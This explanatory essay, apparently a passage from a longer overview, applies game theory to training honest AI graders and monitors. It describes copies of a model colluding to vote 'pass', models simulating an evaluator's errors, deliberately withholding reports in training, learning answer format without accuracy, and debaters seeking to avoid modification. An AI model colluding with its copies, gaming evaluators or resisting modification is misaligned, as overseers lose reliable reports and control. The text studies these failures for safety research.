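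A developer can look for the failure by training a model with a weak evaluator, then testing it on questions that the evaluator gets wrong but a stronger check can settle. An honest policy would answer these correctly, while a simulator would repeat the evaluator's mistakes. The test can't cover questions that no available check can settle.

### Copies that change together

Oesterheld (2019) points out in *Approval-directed agency* that successful software normally has many copies. If two graders are copies with the same weights, every training update changes both, whereas Nash equilibrium is defined by what happens when only one player changes strategy.

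The earlier example of two graders who each earn 1 for a correct vote, plus 2 if the other votes "pass", shows why this matters. Each cell gives the reward of copy 1, then that of copy 2:

| | Copy 2 votes "fail" (honest) | Copy 2 votes "pass" |
|---|---|---|
| **Copy 1 votes "fail" (honest)** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Copy 1 votes "pass"** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

Honesty is strictly dominant. But if both copies share a policy that votes "pass" with probability *q*, each earns 1 + *q* on average, so both earn more as the policy becomes less honest.

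The direction of training depends on how the algorithm assigns credit:

- **Each vote earns its own grader's reward.** Voting "pass" always costs 1, so *q* falls towards 0.
- **Each vote earns the two rewards added together.** Voting "pass" costs the voter 1 but gives the other copy 2, so *q* rises towards 1.
- **The developer keeps the version of the model with the highest average reward.** A version that always votes "pass" beats an honest one by 2 to 1, even if every training update favoured honesty.

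*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* tried the first kind of credit on Kimi K2.6, a large language model, which played a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each copy earned 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected, while a lone defector earned 2 and a lone cooperator lost 1. The researchers sampled 16 responses to each prompt, scored each by its average payoff against the others, and reinforced it according to how far its score exceeded the group's average. A cooperator can never beat that average, so training pushed the model to defect, although the copies would all earn more by cooperating. In the grading table, the same pressure favors honest votes, because honesty is the dominant strategy there.

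A model might also reach the joint choice by reasoning. In an early sample, Kimi reasoned that it should cooperate because a copy reading the same prompt would make the same choice. Two graders that reasoned this way about the table would both vote "pass". Freezing one participant and training the other further would not reveal the problem, because neither copy gains by changing alone. A better test is to pair the model with a different one and see whether its reports change.

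Rewarding each copy of the model only for its own checked vote prevents the copies from raising either reward by changing their votes together. When nobody can check the answer, using different models helps only to the extent that their errors are unrelated.

Sharing weights also does little to help three copies that are stuck on a wrong, unanimous "pass". If each copy votes honestly with probability 1%, the majority verdict is right only about 0.03% of the time. A small joint change towards honesty therefore earns almost no extra reward, though a large one would correct the verdict.

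UK AISI poses as an open question which solution concepts suit interactions between AI systems that can show each other their code or reasoning and so make credible commitments. It suggests that subgame perfection, a standard refinement of Nash equilibrium that excludes empty threats, may be too narrow. It also asks how to define precisely the independence a protocol needs when it relies on one AI system to monitor another.

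### Reports the policy never makes

In theory, a dominant strategy beats every alternative, but training compares only the reports that the policy produces. Suppose a grader gives an honest report once in every 1,000 attempts, and the developer samples 16 responses to each of 10,000 questions. About 160 of the questions, or 1.6%, will have an honest response to reinforce. If the grader is honest only once in a million attempts, there is an 85% chance that none of the 160,000 responses will be honest. The replicator dynamic used earlier does not show this problem because every update includes even the rarest report.

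When a model never makes a certain kind of report, its rewards stay flat, as they would at an equilibrium. The developer therefore has to count how often each kind of report occurs to tell the two cases apart. The solver that learned to abstain on every LiveCodeBench problem is an example of the risk, because a model that never attempts an answer produces no correct answers for training to reward.

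If a model doesn't give a certain report, developers can make that report more likely by first training on examples of it or by changing the prompt. Casademunt (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, examined Chinese models trained to suppress politically sensitive facts. Qwen3 models often made false statements about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answered correctly, so reward would have some correct answers to reinforce. Putting a few examples in the prompt was among the most reliable ways to get more truthful answers.

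A model that knows it is in training might also deliberately avoid a report, rather than miss it by chance during sampling.

### When the truth is too hard to find

Friedl and colleagues set limited computation aside and assume that agents make the best possible use of what they know. Real models often can't find the best answer, and training then reinforces other behavior that earns reward.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the usual pattern, in which a developer rewards correct answers and gives a few extra points for the right format, such as putting the final answer in a box. If the model can't yet solve the problems, it quickly learns the format while its accuracy stays near zero. Suppose one response in 1,000 is correct. With 16 responses per question, some will usually have the box and some won't, so training can reinforce the box on most questions but a correct answer on only about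 one in 60. The total reward rises, so the developer has to track format and accuracy separately to notice the failure. Starting with easier problems, or withholding the format points until some answers are correct, would make accuracy easier to reinforce.

The game between solver and auditor has a similar limit. Agarwal and colleagues show that the designer can place its equilibrium anywhere by choosing the rewards, but note that the models may have no weights that reach it. In the earlier example, raising the reward for a catch to 7.4 gives 90% good answers in equilibrium. If only correct solutions count as good, a solver that can solve just 40% of the problems won't reach 90%.

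Honesty is easier for a model to achieve than correctness because, as Friedl and colleagues point out, a model with limited knowledge can always report its best guess, even when that guess is wrong. This favours proper scoring rules, under which a model that can't solve a problem still does best by stating a low confidence. It helps less in debate, where the honest side may have to locate a flaw that nobody can find.

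According to UK AISI, predictions about powerful systems currently combine extrapolation from today's models, equilibrium calculations for players with unlimited computation, and complexity theory for players with limited computation. It asks whether behavioural economics would predict something different.

### Beyond the rewarded questions

The theory also assumes that the player always faces the scheme's payoffs. A deployed model usually answers without any reward, so its honesty depends on how well what it learned in training generalizes to deployment.

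Some evidence suggests that honesty does spread from one topic to another. Casademunt found that fine-tuning the censored models on general honesty data, without targeting the censored topics, was also among the most reliable ways to increase truthful answers about those topics. The strongest methods also worked on larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. But the confidence training by Damani and colleagues carried over only partly to unfamiliar questions.

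*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a separate honest persona to review the main model's behaviour. Most of its measurements come from a single Anthropic model that researchers had deliberately made flawed, and the method has not been tested on other kinds of misbehaviour. The persona sometimes wrote an accurate review and then gave the wrong pass-or-fail verdict.

Training can also teach attitudes that nobody intended to teach. After the prisoner's dilemma training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to choose causal decision theory when asked which theory of rational choice is correct. Causal decision theory tells a player to treat its copy's choice as fixed, which Nash equilibrium also assumes. On a benchmark of 130 questions about decision theory, 24 answers moved from evidential to causal decision theory, and 2 moved the other way. Training had made the model more like the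 player that game theory assumes, even on abstract questions that earned no reward.

The effect depended on how the researchers asked. Kimi called cooperation with a copy irrational in 18 of 20 answers after training, compared with none before. When they asked whether LessWrong, a forum whose users tend to favour cooperation, recommends irrational behaviour in this game, Kimi never said yes, before or after training. The researchers chose a simple setting to make the effect easy to observe and have no estimate of its size in commercial training.

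*Physics of RL* is a post about toy models of how reward-seeking emerges. In a comment on it, a reader conjectures that training favours a general habit of seeking reward when that habit transfers between tasks more readily than the model learns the skills specific to each task.

A developer can also keep applying the rewards after deployment by spot-checking the model's answers and training on the results, but only for questions that someone can eventually settle.

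### Incentives or character

People disagree about how much a developer should rely on incentives. Agarwal and colleagues start from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 account of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance and severity of punishment. Supporters of their approach compare it to a market, which can work without anyone inspecting each trader's character. They would design rewards, audits and penalties so that good behaviour is the stable outcome.

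Critics object that this assumes a reliable way of settling answers. A developer with such a process, even a costly one, can reward whatever it approves without considering the model's character. Otherwise, the developer wants good behaviour that it cannot check, so it has to care about how the model generalises, which is much of what people mean by character. The critics also say the approach neglects methods that examine or change a model's internal workings. Supporters reply that shaping incentives is the more general problem, because human character is a product of social pressure and evolution. They also allow for an imperfect settling process, such as a debate.

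The reply explains where character might come from but doesn't show that a particular set of rewards will produce it. The calculation with a judge that was right 90% of the time showed that random mistakes in the settling process are tolerable. Predictable mistakes teach the model to simulate the judge, and even if the process makes no mistakes in training, a policy that simulates the judge earns the same reward as the honest one. The critics are therefore right that incentives need to be backed by evidence about how models generalise. Agarwal and colleagues accept some of these limits. They say that coding tests give unusually clean feedback, and they present their method as an addition to safeguards such as restricted permissions.

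In its agenda, UK AISI treats training as part of the design problem. It asks how a debate would change if the debaters knew that their answers could alter their preferences and wanted to avoid being modified. It also suggests extending mechanism design so that the designer chooses among training environments, as an employer chooses among contracts.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a mechanism-design project led by Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues. Part of the project models how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time. Another part studies "memory design", in which developers shape a system's behaviour by building it to remember or deliberately forget, an option that designers of schemes for people do not have.
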